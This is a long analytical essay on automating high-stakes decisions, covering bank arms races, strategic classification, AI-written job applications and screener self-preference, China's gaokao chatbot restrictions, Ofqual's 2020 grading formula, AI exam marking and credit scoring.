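Redesign makes sense when reviewers have useful knowledge that the current process wastes. A loan officer who could phone the plumber, but has 29 seconds per file, may be helped more by fewer files than by better software. The bank can test the new process on past cases with known mistakes before relying on it. Green would require the agency to publish evidence that its oversight works and get democratic approval before using the system. For a system already in use, a regulator could set a deadline for that evidence and decide in advance whether to remove the reviewer or the system if the agency misses it.

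## Checking for an arms race, and whether an advance commitment would stop it

A bank that discovers its loan software makes worse decisions than its staff might still keep the software, because rival banks approve loans in minutes and it would lose customers to them. If every bank does the same, they may all end up worse off than if none had automated. A ban can help them escape this arms race, even though each bank, deciding on its own, would be right to automate.

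### Who is racing

Sometimes the institutions making these decisions race each other to automate. Lenders automate to give faster answers, and armies may automate targeting because they fear an enemy will act first. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, two firms can similarly race to adopt a shared ranking method.

Contestants can also get into an arms race with each other. Suppose 1,000 candidates compete for 100 places, and each pays €500 for AI coaching that adds ten points to her mark without teaching her anything useful. Together they spend €500,000, and the same 100 people get in as would have without the coaching. But any one candidate who stopped paying would lose ten points relative to the rest.

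Contestants may also race against the judge. For example, job applicants learn what a screening system rewards, the employer changes the system, and the applicants adapt again.

A ban on AI deciding contests binds only the institutions that decide them. It could stop two banks from racing to automate loan decisions, but test candidates would keep buying coaching even if people marked every essay. Anyone who cites an arms race as a reason for a ban should check that it would bind the parties who are racing.

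### A race between two banks

Suppose two banks can each keep human loan officers or automate. The table shows their yearly profits in millions of euros, using invented figures.

| | Bank B stays human | Bank B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A stays human** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **Bank A automates** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If only one of two competing banks automates its loan decisions, it wins customers by answering faster. If both automate, neither gains customers from it, and both have to pay for the software and for the bad loans it approves.

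If Bank B keeps human decision-makers, Bank A earns 3 by doing the same and 4 by automating. If Bank B automates, Bank A earns 1 by keeping human decision-makers and 2 by automating. Bank A therefore earns 1 more by automating whatever Bank B does, and the same is true for Bank B. So both automate and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if neither had automated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

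The banks could promise each other to stay human, but each would still gain 1 by breaking the promise. Suppose a regulator fines any bank that automates €2 million, and detects a breach with probability *p*. The expected fine is 2*p*, so it cancels the gain only if:

2*p* ≥ 1, or *p* ≥ 1/2

If the regulator detects 40% of breaches, the expected fine is €0.8 million and a bank still comes out €0.2 million ahead by cheating. Doubling the fine to €4 million would lower the required detection rate to 25%. Better software would raise the required rate. If being the only bank to automate earned €5 million instead of €4 million, a €2 million fine would deter cheating only if the regulator detected every breach.

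Breaches are hard to detect because a bank can let software decide on loans and have an employee sign the letters. A regulator that sees only the letters will probably catch far fewer than half of the breaches, so it needs access to the bank's records and staff.

Small changes to the payoffs would change which rule is appropriate. If each bank earned 3.5 when both automated, they would not be in an arms race, and a ban would cost each of them 0.5. If a bank earned only 2.5 by automating while the other did not, each would prefer to keep human decision-makers as long as it trusted the other to do the same. The regulator might then only need to inspect both banks and publish the results.

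A regulator could ask each bank in confidence whether it would give up its software if every rival had to as well. If most say yes, they are probably in a race. But the table leaves out the borrowers, who may like quick answers. An agreement not to compete on speed could protect the banks' profits and leave their customers worse off.

### When contestants adapt to the judge

Computer scientists study the race between contestants and their judge as "strategic classification". Moritz Hardt and his co-authors introduced the idea in *Strategic Classification* (2015), which describes a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury chooses a rule for accepting people, and the Contestant then spends money or effort to change how she appears under that rule. Often she changes what the Jury measures without changing what it cares about.

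Suppose a college admits everyone who scores at least 60 on a test, and without coaching, exactly the people who can do the course score that high. Coaching then becomes available at €100 per point, and a place is worth €1,000 to each candidate. Anyone who would have scored 50 to 59 will now pay to reach 60, so the college admits people who can't do the course.

The college can respond by raising the cut-off to 70. Then only people who would have scored at least 60 without coaching find it worthwhile to reach it, so the college again admits exactly the right people. But a capable candidate who would have scored 65 now has to spend €500 on coaching she didn't need before.

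Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the "social burden". For a rule *f*, it is the average, across everyone who deserves acceptance, of the smallest cost each must pay to get accepted:

social burden of *f* = E[ min *c*(*x*, *x*′) over all *x*′ with *f*(*x*′) = 1, given *y* = 1 ]

Here *x* is how a person appears now, *x*′ is how she could appear instead, *c* is the cost of the change, and *y* = 1 means that she deserves acceptance. Suppose half of the capable candidates would score 65 without coaching and the other half 75. If the cut-off is 60, the burden is zero. If it is 70, the lower-scoring half pay €500 each and the others pay nothing, so the burden is €250.

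Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off holds generally under their assumptions, mainly that looking more likely to succeed takes more effort or money. When an institution improves accuracy by using a stricter rule than it would if nobody gamed it, the burden on qualified people always rises. The paper recommends a rule between the two extremes. If the college set its cut-off at 65, it would admit some people who would have scored only 55, but the capable candidates at 65 would not need to raise their scores.

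The burden can also fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. Suppose one candidate has to pay €200 per point for coaching, perhaps because she lives far from a city. If she would score 62 without it, reaching 70 would cost her €1,600. She gives up, although she could have done the course. The paper shows that the gap in burden between groups can widen as the institution becomes more accurate.

The college may also struggle to find the best rule. *Strategic Classification* proves that, for general kinds of cost, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a rule that small changes can't improve. These are worst-case results, so a particular college's problem may be easier.

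Human judges face the same race, since applicants have always tried to work out what recruiters like. But an applicant can test hundreds of drafts on a commercial AI model before she applies, and she can't do that with a recruiter. An organisation that uses a widely available model as its judge therefore makes gaming easier. It can limit the damage by rewarding changes that are worth making. Paying off a debt, for instance, can improve both a borrower's score and her ability to repay a new loan. Opening an extra credit line just to raise the score, as Milli and colleagues say some creditworthy Americans do, helps nobody.

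### AI-written job applications

The best evidence of an arms race among contestants comes from Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for small online jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63 after ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

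The researchers used a language model to score how well each application fitted the job. Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher raised an applicant's chance of being hired as much as asking for $25.67 less in pay. From March 2024, the figure was $14.85. Scores had also become more spread out, so the value of each extra point fell more steeply, from about $9 to about $3.

Before ChatGPT, employers had good reason to value well-tailored applications, because applicants who spent longer usually wrote better-tailored ones, and those who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time. After ChatGPT, a well-tailored application no longer predicted whether the person hired would complete the job.

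Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on hiring by modeling the market before ChatGPT and simulating what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Applications had not lost all of this information by 2024.

In the simulation, workers as a whole lost 4% of their gains from the market, even though they no longer had to spend time on applications. This looks like an arms race, but the least able workers benefited because they got more work, so they would have no reason to support a ban on AI-written applications. Employers had little reason to support one either, because lower wages made up for hiring less able people.

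A ban would also be hard to enforce. Employers on Freelancer.com can't see who used the AI tool, so the chance of detecting a breach is probably well below half. The penalty for a breach on a small coding job can't be very large either.

Using an AI system to screen applications can give applicants another reason to join an arms race. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had language models write their own versions of 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI tools became common. The models generally preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs.

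Simple changes reduced this preference by 17% to 63%. The researchers either told the model to ignore who had written the CV, or combined its vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. The experiment used older models such as GPT-4o, so its exact figures may not apply to current screening systems.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a market where every applicant uses AI. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates, and nine of those models scored the letters out of ten. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the most favoured model's letters scored 0.45 points above average. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points. Models small enough to run free on an applicant's laptop came last in both tests.

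Even with the CV, the choice of writer could affect who got through. In the worst pairing, weaker candidates who used a favoured writer displaced about two of every 25 strong candidates who used a less favoured one. Pagan and colleagues did not include letters written by people, so the study can't show how much an applicant would lose by writing her own letter.

Replacing the AI screener with a recruiter would remove a model's preference for its own writing, but it wouldn't make AI-written letters informative again. An employer that keeps the AI screener can at least test it with letters from several models. The evidence suggests that the employer should also always show the screener the CV, though the effect of adding the CV varies by model. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most affected by the choice of writer when it saw only letters, but the least affected when it also saw CVs. DeepSeek V3.2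 became more biased when it saw the CVs.

### Changing what the contest rewards

An employer who ignores cover letters doesn't have to detect which ones were written by AI. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, asked when an employer should do this. In their model, the employer sees applicants' credentials and work history but has to infer their other qualities from material they can polish, such as a cover letter. Some applicants can polish this material more easily than others, but this skill doesn't make them better at the job.

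As applicants differ more in this skill, the best hiring rule gets closer to using credentials and work history alone. This result takes into account applicants' costs as well as the value of good hires, and it holds across all possible rules, including those that involve chance. Even when letters no longer affect who gets hired, asking for them can impose costs on applicants close to the full value of the job. Because the employer doesn't bear those costs, it may keep asking for letters.

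Qian and Yu also propose a two-track compromise. The employer hires people with strong credentials without asking for a letter or a take-home task, and lets some of the others try to qualify by submitting one. This gives people with weak credentials another chance, although the second track fills fewer places as applicants differ more in polishing skill.

The model assumes that, among people with similar credentials, skill at polishing is unrelated to ability. The paper acknowledges evidence that AI helps weaker writers most, which could make this assumption false. Credentials can also be a poor guide to ability. Galdin and Silbert estimated that the characteristics employers could see on Freelancer.com, such as reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability. Ignoring applications there would end the arms race but leave employers with little information about ability.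 A paid trial task or a supervised test would give them more.

Financial markets offer a clearer example of changing the rules. Suppose a firm offers to sell a share for €100, and public news raises its value to €101. The firm rushes to cancel the offer while other firms rush to accept it. Because the exchange processes messages one at a time, whoever is first, even by a millionth of a second, gains €1. Every firm therefore has a reason to buy faster equipment, even if its rivals do the same.

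Cramton, Budish and Shim argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that this race is a symptom of bad market design. They found that competition had raised the speed firms needed to exploit these opportunities without reducing their size or frequency. They propose collecting orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then trading them all at one price. The seller would usually have time to cancel, and if it didn't, the buyers would have to outbid each other instead of racing. Being slightly faster would help only with news that arrived just before the interval ended.

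This reform avoids the problem of detecting breaches because nobody has to find or ban fast computers. But it needs someone who controls the rules of the contest. An exchange or an exam board has that control, while nobody has it over two armies at war.

*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that major exchanges had not adopted the proposal. Some European trading venues run similar auctions, but *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that these operate alongside continuous trading, where being faster is still profitable. According to *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026), activity in Europe's frequent auctions increased between 2022 and 2025, but their drawback is that every trader has to wait, including those in a hurry. The American exchange IEX instead delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds.

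### Switching off AI tools during China's entrance exam

China has tried restricting contestants' tools directly. During the national university entrance exam, the gaokao, in June 2025, Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended image recognition, as Fortune (2025) reported. This stopped students from photographing questions to get answers. When users asked why, the chatbots cited the fairness of the exam.

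The companies imposed the restrictions again in 2026, when 12.9 million people registered for the exam, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). On the morning of 7 June, journalists from Southern Metropolis Daily tested the restrictions outside an exam site in Shenzhen. Wu and Huo reported in *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？* (2026) that ByteDance's Doubao refused a picture of a mock exam paper and told one of the journalists that the feature would reopen after each session. Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek also refused it once the exam had started.

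The restrictions are narrow. Segye Ilbo's *中, 대입시험 기간 AI 문제풀이 기능도 통제* (2026), citing the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, reported before the exam that companies would block the relevant features only during exam hours and would not restrict everyday questions. It added that companies had imposed the 2025 restrictions in response to regulators' demands, and that the 2026 restrictions would be stricter.

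This arrangement avoids the usual problems of an arms race. If one company had switched off its feature alone, students could have used a rival's, and the company would have lost users without preventing any cheating. Regulators pressed all the main companies to act together, so none had to fear that. Anyone with a phone can check compliance in a minute, so a breach would almost certainly be detected. Each company gives up only a few features for a few hours.

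Nobody knows how much cheating the restrictions prevented. World Journal's *豆包、騰訊元寶…中國高考期間 多家AI平台證實禁識圖答題* (2026) reported shortly before the exam that there had been no public case of cheating with AI. Some parents thought the restrictions were excessive because exam halls already had signal blockers and metal detectors. Some office workers complained about losing work tools.

The restrictions also didn't stop AI from being used to judge candidates. A notice at the Shenzhen exam site said that an AI system was monitoring them for signs of cheating. The gaokao is therefore good evidence that a government can coordinate a brief restriction on contestants' tools, but weak evidence that it could keep banks or exam boards from using AI to make decisions. A bank would have to stop using its AI software all year, and outsiders couldn't check that it had by sending a photograph, as they could with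 a chatbot.

### The case for committing early

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a party can gain by limiting its own options. If an army burns the bridge behind it, the enemy has more reason to believe the army will stand and fight.

In the two-bank example, though, a commitment by one bank would backfire. If Bank A irrevocably committed to not automating, Bank B would earn 4 by automating and only 3 by not automating, so it would automate and leave Bank A with 1. Bank A should instead make its commitment conditional on Bank B making the same one, or ask for a law that binds both. Committing alone makes sense if a bank that automates alone would earn only 2.5, because Bank B would then prefer not to automate once it knew that Bank A wouldn't. Company pledges that bind one firm but not its rivals are vulnerable to the same pressure.

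In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster described another reason to commit, which is to protect yourself from your own later choices. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and what other ships do doesn't matter. An exam board that expects a budget crisis might likewise promise now to keep its examiners, because it knows it would be tempted to accept poor software to save money.

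Keeping human decision-makers is also cheaper than bringing them back. Suppose an exam board has 200 examiners, and after five years of automated marking it has 20. If training an examiner costs €5,000, returning to human marking would cost €900,000, and the new examiners would lack the experience of those who left. Once its examiners stop marking, the board also can no longer measure whether they make fewer errors than the software.

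Uses can also spread. An exam board might buy software for practice tests, then use it to check the marks given by human examiners, and finally let it set the marks itself. Each step looks small, and by the last one the board already has a contract, trained staff and a supplier that wants to keep the business. If the board sets a clear limit at the start, it has to stop and decide before going further.

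The board could avoid this by paying some examiners to keep marking a sample of essays, which would preserve both their skills and the comparison. If that costs much less than giving up the software, it is a better way to prevent the loss of skills than a ban.

### Committing before the facts are known

The best time to commit is also when people know least about the system. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to control early on, when its effects are hard to foresee, but hard to change by the time those effects are clear. A ban adopted too early can therefore stop something useful. In the invented bail example, a permanent ban on the program would mean more needless jailings every year.

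Elster later became more doubtful about applying the story of Ulysses to whole societies. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he stressed that people who write constitutions often bind others instead of themselves. A parliament that permanently bars AI from marking exams also binds others. Most people living under the ban in 30 years will have had no say in it, and they will know far more about the software.

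A temporary ban can be better than either a permanent one or none. Suppose an exam board thinks there is a 70% chance that marking software would bring benefits of 2 a year for ten years, and a 30% chance that it would start an arms race that can't be stopped and does 50 in total harm. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 50, or −1. A permanent ban has a value of 0. If the board waits two years, learns which case it is in, and adopts the software for the remaining eight years only if it is safe, the expected value is 0.7 × 16, or 11.2.

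That advantage disappears if the board learns nothing in those two years. Running the software alongside examiners would reveal its error rate, but not how candidates would try to game it, because they have no reason to try until its marks count. To learn about an arms race, the board needs evidence from a place where the software already decides marks, or from a small trial with real consequences and a way to compensate candidates who lose out unfairly.

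A review date can also weaken the commitment. If both banks expect the ban to end in two years, each may buy software and dismiss loan officers before then, making the ban very hard to renew. The rule should therefore say what happens if the legislature does not act. A sunset clause, under which the ban lapses unless renewed, suits a case where the evidence of harm is thin. Where adoption would be hard to reverse, the ban should continue unless the legislature lifts it.

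The rule should also state in advance what evidence would justify lifting the ban. For the two banks, that could be evidence that if both automated, both would earn more and borrowers would be no worse off. Without such a test, the review could become a dispute between the bank that has spent the most on software and the officials who have to explain why the bank can't use it.

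## Working through the checks for tests and exams

If software mismarks a Friday spelling quiz, the teacher can correct it on Monday. A pupil can lose her university place over the same mistake in a national exam. The stakes for coursework that counts towards a grade fall between the two.

It also matters whether the number of places is fixed. Any number of pupils can do well in a quiz, so an undeserved mark for one harms nobody else. An entrance test for 100 places is zero-sum. National exams are harder to classify, because one pupil's good grade doesn't normally lower another's, but universities use the grades to fill a limited number of places. In England in 2020, a formula also made pupils compete with their classmates for the grades themselves.

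### How a formula set A-level grades in 2020

A-levels are the exams that many English pupils take at about 18, and universities usually make offers that depend on the results. In March 2020, the government cancelled the exams because of COVID-19 and asked for grades that followed a similar pattern to earlier years. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, chose a statistical formula to produce them. The formula did not use machine learning, so a ban on "AI" might not have covered it.

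Teachers gave each pupil the grade they thought she would have achieved, and ranked her against her classmates in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains how the formula then set the grades for a large class:

1. It took the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in the subject over the previous three years.
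2. It adjusted that distribution if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.
3. It gave out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
4. It set national cut-offs to match a prediction for the whole country, which could move pupils who were close to a boundary.

In Ofqual's example, a school's last 89 pupils got 6 A*s (the top grade), 11 As, 21 Bs, 28 Cs, 13 Ds, 6 Es and 4 fails. Suppose this year's class has 30 pupils with similar earlier results. Before the national adjustment, the class gets 2 A*s, 4 As, 7 Bs, 9 Cs, 5 Ds, 2 Es and one fail. The pupil ranked seventh gets a B even if her teacher gave her an A. The pupil ranked last fails even if she would have passed the exam, and if the teacher had ranked her higher, another pupil would have failed instead.

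Ofqual ignored the teachers' grades for large classes because they were too generous overall. Almost all the teachers it interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Ofqual calculated that using teachers' grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Research also suggested that teachers are better at ranking pupils than at estimating their grades.

Small classes needed different treatment because a school's history says little about them. If a school had entered three pupils in a subject and one had failed, the formula would predict that a third of the next class would fail. Ofqual measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of pupils this year, *n*, and in the earlier years, *h*:

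size = 2 / (1/*n* + 1/*h*)

The formula counted a class of 8 in a school with 24 earlier pupils as a class of 12. For classes with a calculated size below 15, it gave some weight to the teachers' grades, and for the smallest classes it used only those grades.

This rule helped private schools, which have more small classes. In Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), small classes accounted for about 8% of A-level entries at private schools but only 0.6% at sixth-form colleges, which are mostly large and state-funded. Under the formula, the share of grades at A or above rose from 2019 by 5.4 percentage points at private schools and 0.2 points at sixth-form colleges. Ofqual found no evidence of systematic bias against disadvantaged pupils, but the class-size rule still produced a large difference between types of school.

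### Why the government's exam regulator gave way

The results came out on 13 August. The formula had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' 718,276 grades, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most of the cuts were by one grade, but 3.3% of all grades fell by two and 0.2% by three or more, according to Research Professional News' *But Ucas reveals record number of disadvantaged young people heading to university*. About 70% of students had at least one grade changed.

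A lowered grade was not necessarily wrong. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reported that 37.7% of the teachers' grades were A or above. Among final grades the figure was 27.6%, still 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019. At the national level, the formula did what the government had asked for, but nobody could show that it had graded any particular pupil correctly.

Ofqual had tested the formula on results from 2019. Excluding schools with fewer than ten pupils in a subject, the formula put more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their actual result in 51 of 55 subjects. But a pupil can lose a university offer by one grade. The test also assumed that teachers would rank their pupils perfectly, so the real accuracy was probably lower.

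Pupils had almost no way to challenge their grades. They couldn't ask for a re-mark because they hadn't sat an exam. The government promised appeals based on mock exams, but Ofqual suspended the criteria within hours of publishing them. Pupils could sit an exam in the autumn, but that was too late for most courses starting that year.

On 17 August, Ofqual announced that every pupil would get the higher of the two grades. As a result, 97.8% of final grades matched the teacher's. By then, according to the admissions service UCAS, about 15,000 pupils had lost their first-choice university place because of the formula.

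Going back to human judgement caused its own problems. The share of grades at A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019, so more pupils met their offers than universities had planned for. The share rose by 17.1 points at independent schools and 9.7 points at sixth-form colleges. Ofqual attributes part of this gap to the number of independent-school pupils near the top of the grade range, and the colleges gained more at grade C or above. But EPI's *A level results 2020 analysis* (2020) also warned that teachers' assessments tend to favour more advantaged pupils. A rule that only barred the formula would have prevented the downgrades without making the grades reliable.

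### The rule against a sole AI marker

Ofqual does not allow AI to be the only marker of a student's work in the qualifications it regulates. Under its conditions, assessors must understand the marking criteria and apply them accurately and consistently, and Ofqual takes this to require human judgement. Its chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 that AI still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. If the software improves, it will make fewer mistakes, but it may still be hard to challenge.

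Ofqual published Williamson's working paper on the question, *Principles of AI use in marking*, the same month. The paper compares four kinds of AI marking system. It also describes a simpler kind that follows fixed rules, such as giving one mark for the word "oxygen".

| System | How it learns to mark | Does the same answer always get the same mark? | Can experts trace how it reached a mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
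| Feature-based engine | From human-marked answers, using features its designers choose, such as range of vocabulary | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network | From human-marked answers, finding its own features | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuned language model | From a vast amount of general text, then from human-marked answers | Not necessarily | No |
| Prompted language model | From general text, then a mark scheme and perhaps a few examples | Not necessarily | No |

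The first three systems can learn examiners' biases from the marks used to train them. Both kinds of language model can also learn biases from general text.

English exam boards have a practical reason to prefer a prompted model. They write new questions for each exam and almost never try them on pupils first, so they have no marked answers to train another system on. But the prompted model is also the hardest to check. An exam board would need a separate investigation to show that the model had based its mark on a pupil's whole answer and not just the first half.

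Handwriting adds another problem. Most English exam scripts are handwritten, so software has to transcribe them before it can mark them. If the software uses a language model to transcribe, it may replace an unusual word with a common one or silently correct a mistake, and the pupil is then marked on something she didn't write.

### Why agreement with examiners is not enough

Researchers often test marking software by how often it agrees with an examiner, but the raw percentage can mislead. If an examiner passes 80% of essays, software that passes every essay will agree with her 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

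kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the software that passes everyone, observed and chance agreement are both 80%, so kappa is 0. If two examiners each pass 80% of essays and agree on 86%, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, so kappa is 0.18/0.32, or about 0.56. For marks on a longer scale, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which counts a two-mark disagreement four times as heavily as a one-mark disagreement.

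The right baseline for software is how well examiners agree with each other. A kappa of 0.5 looks poor if two examiners reach 0.9, but normal if they reach only 0.56.

Software that matches this baseline can still be unfair. Suppose two examiners differ by one mark on 400 of 1,000 essays, and neither is harsher than the other. Software gives the same mark as the first examiner on 900 essays, but two marks fewer to each of the 100 pupils writing in a second language. The average squared difference is 0.4 in both cases, and the software agrees with the first examiner on 90% of essays, compared with 60% for the second examiner, but all of its disagreements hurt the same group. According to guidance from the testing organisation ETS, cited by Williamson, examiners disagree with each other partly at random, while software may differ from them systematically.

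High agreement with examiners also doesn't show that the software rewards the right things. If good essays tend to be long, software can predict examiners' marks from length alone, until pupils find out and pad their essays. Most trials can't detect such gaming, because the pupils who wrote the essays expected a person to read them. Williamson reports that engines built on BERT, an early language model, gave undeservedly high marks to essays with shuffled words and to complex-sounding nonsense. An exam board should include essays like these when it tests the software.

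### Trials of language models, and systems already in use

How well language models mark depends heavily on the task. Henkel and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 could match expert markers on short answers to reading questions, without any training on marked answers. In the same year, Johnson and Zhang asked GPT-4o to score essays without giving it examples. It was better at predicting a writer's ethnicity than the essay's score, and the gap between its marks and human marks varied by predicted ethnic group. The researchers couldn't determine which features of the essays were responsible.

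AI marking can also be inconsistent. Tate and colleagues lowered a setting that controls how random a model's output is, expecting steadier marks, but some models' marks varied more. Casabianca and colleagues examined the evidence for using GPT-4 to score a high-stakes writing test and judged it too weak unless the test also used human marks or an older scoring engine.

Williamson concludes from this research that there is no general case yet for AI marking in high-stakes exams, and that each qualification needs its own evidence. The models in these studies are now more than two years old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The need for evidence from each exam still applies, because a new model can also do well on one subject and badly on another. Dyson (2026), in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, reported a speech that year in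 which Bauckham still described AI as "not actually as good as you might think" at marking.

Machine scoring is already well established for essays in the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and in TOEFL, an English test taken by many foreign applicants. These tests set similar tasks year after year, so the cost of collecting evidence is easier to justify than for a new history paper.

Texas has used an automated engine to score written answers in its state school tests since December 2023. People score some of the answers, including those the engine is unsure about. This saves a lot of human marking, but Williamson warns that when people mark some answers and software marks the rest, pupils in the same exam face slightly different criteria. A state that uses this design should also have people mark a random sample of the answers the engine is confident about, and check whether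 the engine refers some groups' answers to people more often than others'.

### What machine marking offers

Machine marking could cost less and give pupils their results sooner. Machines don't get tired, and some systems give the same answer the same mark every time. Human marking is less thorough than many pupils may imagine. English exam boards train examiners and monitor their marks, but they can't afford to have a second person read every script.

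The savings may be smaller than they look, because a board loses part of them if it has to pay examiners to mark a sample of answers to each new question to test the software. Casabianca and colleagues also warn that collecting the evidence for an off-the-shelf model is slow and expensive.

Software is most useful as a check on human marks. Suppose examiners give seriously wrong marks to 50 of 1,000 scripts. Software marks all the scripts separately and flags 100 where its mark is far from the examiner's, including 40 of the 50 mistakes. A senior examiner rereads those 100 without knowing which mark came from the software. If she marks them all correctly, serious mistakes fall from 50 to 10. The software was wrong about the other 60 scripts, but the only effect was that she spent time rereading them.

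Using software as a check also preserves expertise. Many examiners are teachers who mark in the summer and take what they learn back to their classrooms. Williamson points out that replacing them could weaken teaching and leave a board without people to step in when the software fails. Software trained on one year's marks could also keep applying that year's standards after teachers' ideas of good work in the subject have changed.

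Some philosophers argue that it is unfair to demand explanations from software when nobody can observe an examiner's reasoning either. Williamson cites Jocelyn Maclure's reply that institutions make up for individual failings. Exam boards, for example, train markers to a common standard and watch for unusual marks. This is a good reason not to compare software with one examiner working alone, but it doesn't show that a person must mark every script, because a board can also monitor software.

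### AI-written coursework

Pupils can use AI too, and the greatest risk is in work they do at home. Schools Week reported that extended writing makes up 20% of A-levels in history and English. Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), sent in November, says it is increasingly hard to tell reliably whether unsupervised work is entirely the student's own. Ofqual plans to propose changes to coursework in A-level history and the three English A-levels.

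A school might use an AI detector, software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Even if the detector wrongly flags only 1% of honest work, a pupil who hands in ten honest pieces has a 9.6% chance of at least one false accusation, assuming the errors are independent. If the errors instead depend on writing style, most honest pupils will never be accused, but a few will be accused repeatedly. Those few could include pupils who write plainly in a second language.

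An accused pupil can't easily defend herself, because a detector's score doesn't point to a copied source that she could dispute, and there may be no record of how she wrote the essay. Dated drafts help, but she may not have known to keep them, and a determined cheat can fake them. A detector's score should therefore never settle a case. At most, it gives a teacher a reason to ask the pupil about her work, and the teacher should know how often the detector is wrong about pupils like her.

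Changing the assessment is more reliable. A school can have pupils write under supervision or answer questions about their essays in person. China's exam-time restrictions on chatbots would not help with coursework, which pupils write over weeks. But a two-hour supervised exam can't test whether a pupil can research a subject for a month. Where that skill matters, an interview about the finished work would test more of it, but would take much more of teachers' time.

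Supervised exams need protection too. The same letter asks exam boards how they are responding to AI-enabled wearable devices and tells them to ensure that, by summer 2027, school staff have training to spot misuse.

### Which uses pass the checks

Accuracy is the easiest check to pass for short factual answers, provided the board tests the software on each new question. It is much harder for essays, where examiners can reasonably disagree about the right mark.

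Fairness is a bigger concern when one system does all the marking than when many examiners share it. If ten examiners mark a pupil's ten papers, one examiner's generous mark may offset another's harsh one. If a single model marks all ten and takes two marks off each because of her style, she loses 20. A board should therefore look at pupils' total marks as well as comparing groups on each paper.

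To pass the contestability check, the board must keep the pupil's original script and have a person re-mark it without seeing the software's mark. For the human review check, the examiner should at least record her own mark before she sees any suggestion from the software.

Exam boards could end up in an arms race, since English schools can choose which board to use. A board that replaced its examiners with software could offer lower fees or faster results, and others might follow even if their marking got worse. Ofqual's rule prevents this because it binds every board. The rule can't stop pupils from learning what scores well with a marking system, so a board that used software in a smaller role would still have to watch for gaming.

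On the present evidence, these uses seem reasonable:

| Assessment | Software decides alone, or people nearly always follow it | Software suggests a mark | Software checks a human mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom quiz | Yes, if the teacher can correct it | Yes | Yes |
| Graded coursework | No | Only after the teacher has marked it | Yes |
| National exam | Not for essays; possibly for short answers, after tests on each question | Only after the examiner has marked it | Yes |
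| Entrance test with fixed places | As for national exams, with every script near the cut-off marked by people | Only after the examiner has marked it | Yes, before any offers |

The exception for short answers would require Ofqual to change its rule, and Ofqual would need evidence from each qualification before doing so.

The timing of checks matters most when the number of places is fixed, because appeals don't reveal inflated marks. Checking every script before the university makes its offers can catch marks that are too high or too low. Once the offers have gone out, the university can correct an inflated mark only by withdrawing a place or paying for an extra one.

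## Working through the checks for loan approvals

A lender that wrongly refuses someone can grant the loan later, usually without harming anyone else, unlike a university that has already filled its places. But the lender first has to discover the mistake, which is unlikely because of how lenders use scores.

### From a score to a decision

When someone applies for a loan, the lender combines her application with a report from a credit agency, and software estimates how likely she is to default. Many lenders see this estimate as a score. US FICO scores run from 300 to 850, and a higher number means a lower risk. The lender compares the score with a cut-off. Some lenders refuse everyone who doesn't meet it. Others approve the safest applicants automatically, refuse the riskiest and send the rest to an underwriter, an employee who assesses loans. The score may also determine the interest rate.

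Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 10 and a default costs it 90. If the chance of default is *p*, the expected profit is:

10 × (1 − *p*) − 90 × *p* = 10 − 100*p*

This is positive only if *p* is below 10%. The plumber's true risk is 5%, so lending to her is worth an expected 5 to the bank. The false bankruptcy in her file raises the estimated risk to 40%, so the bank calculates an expected loss of 30.

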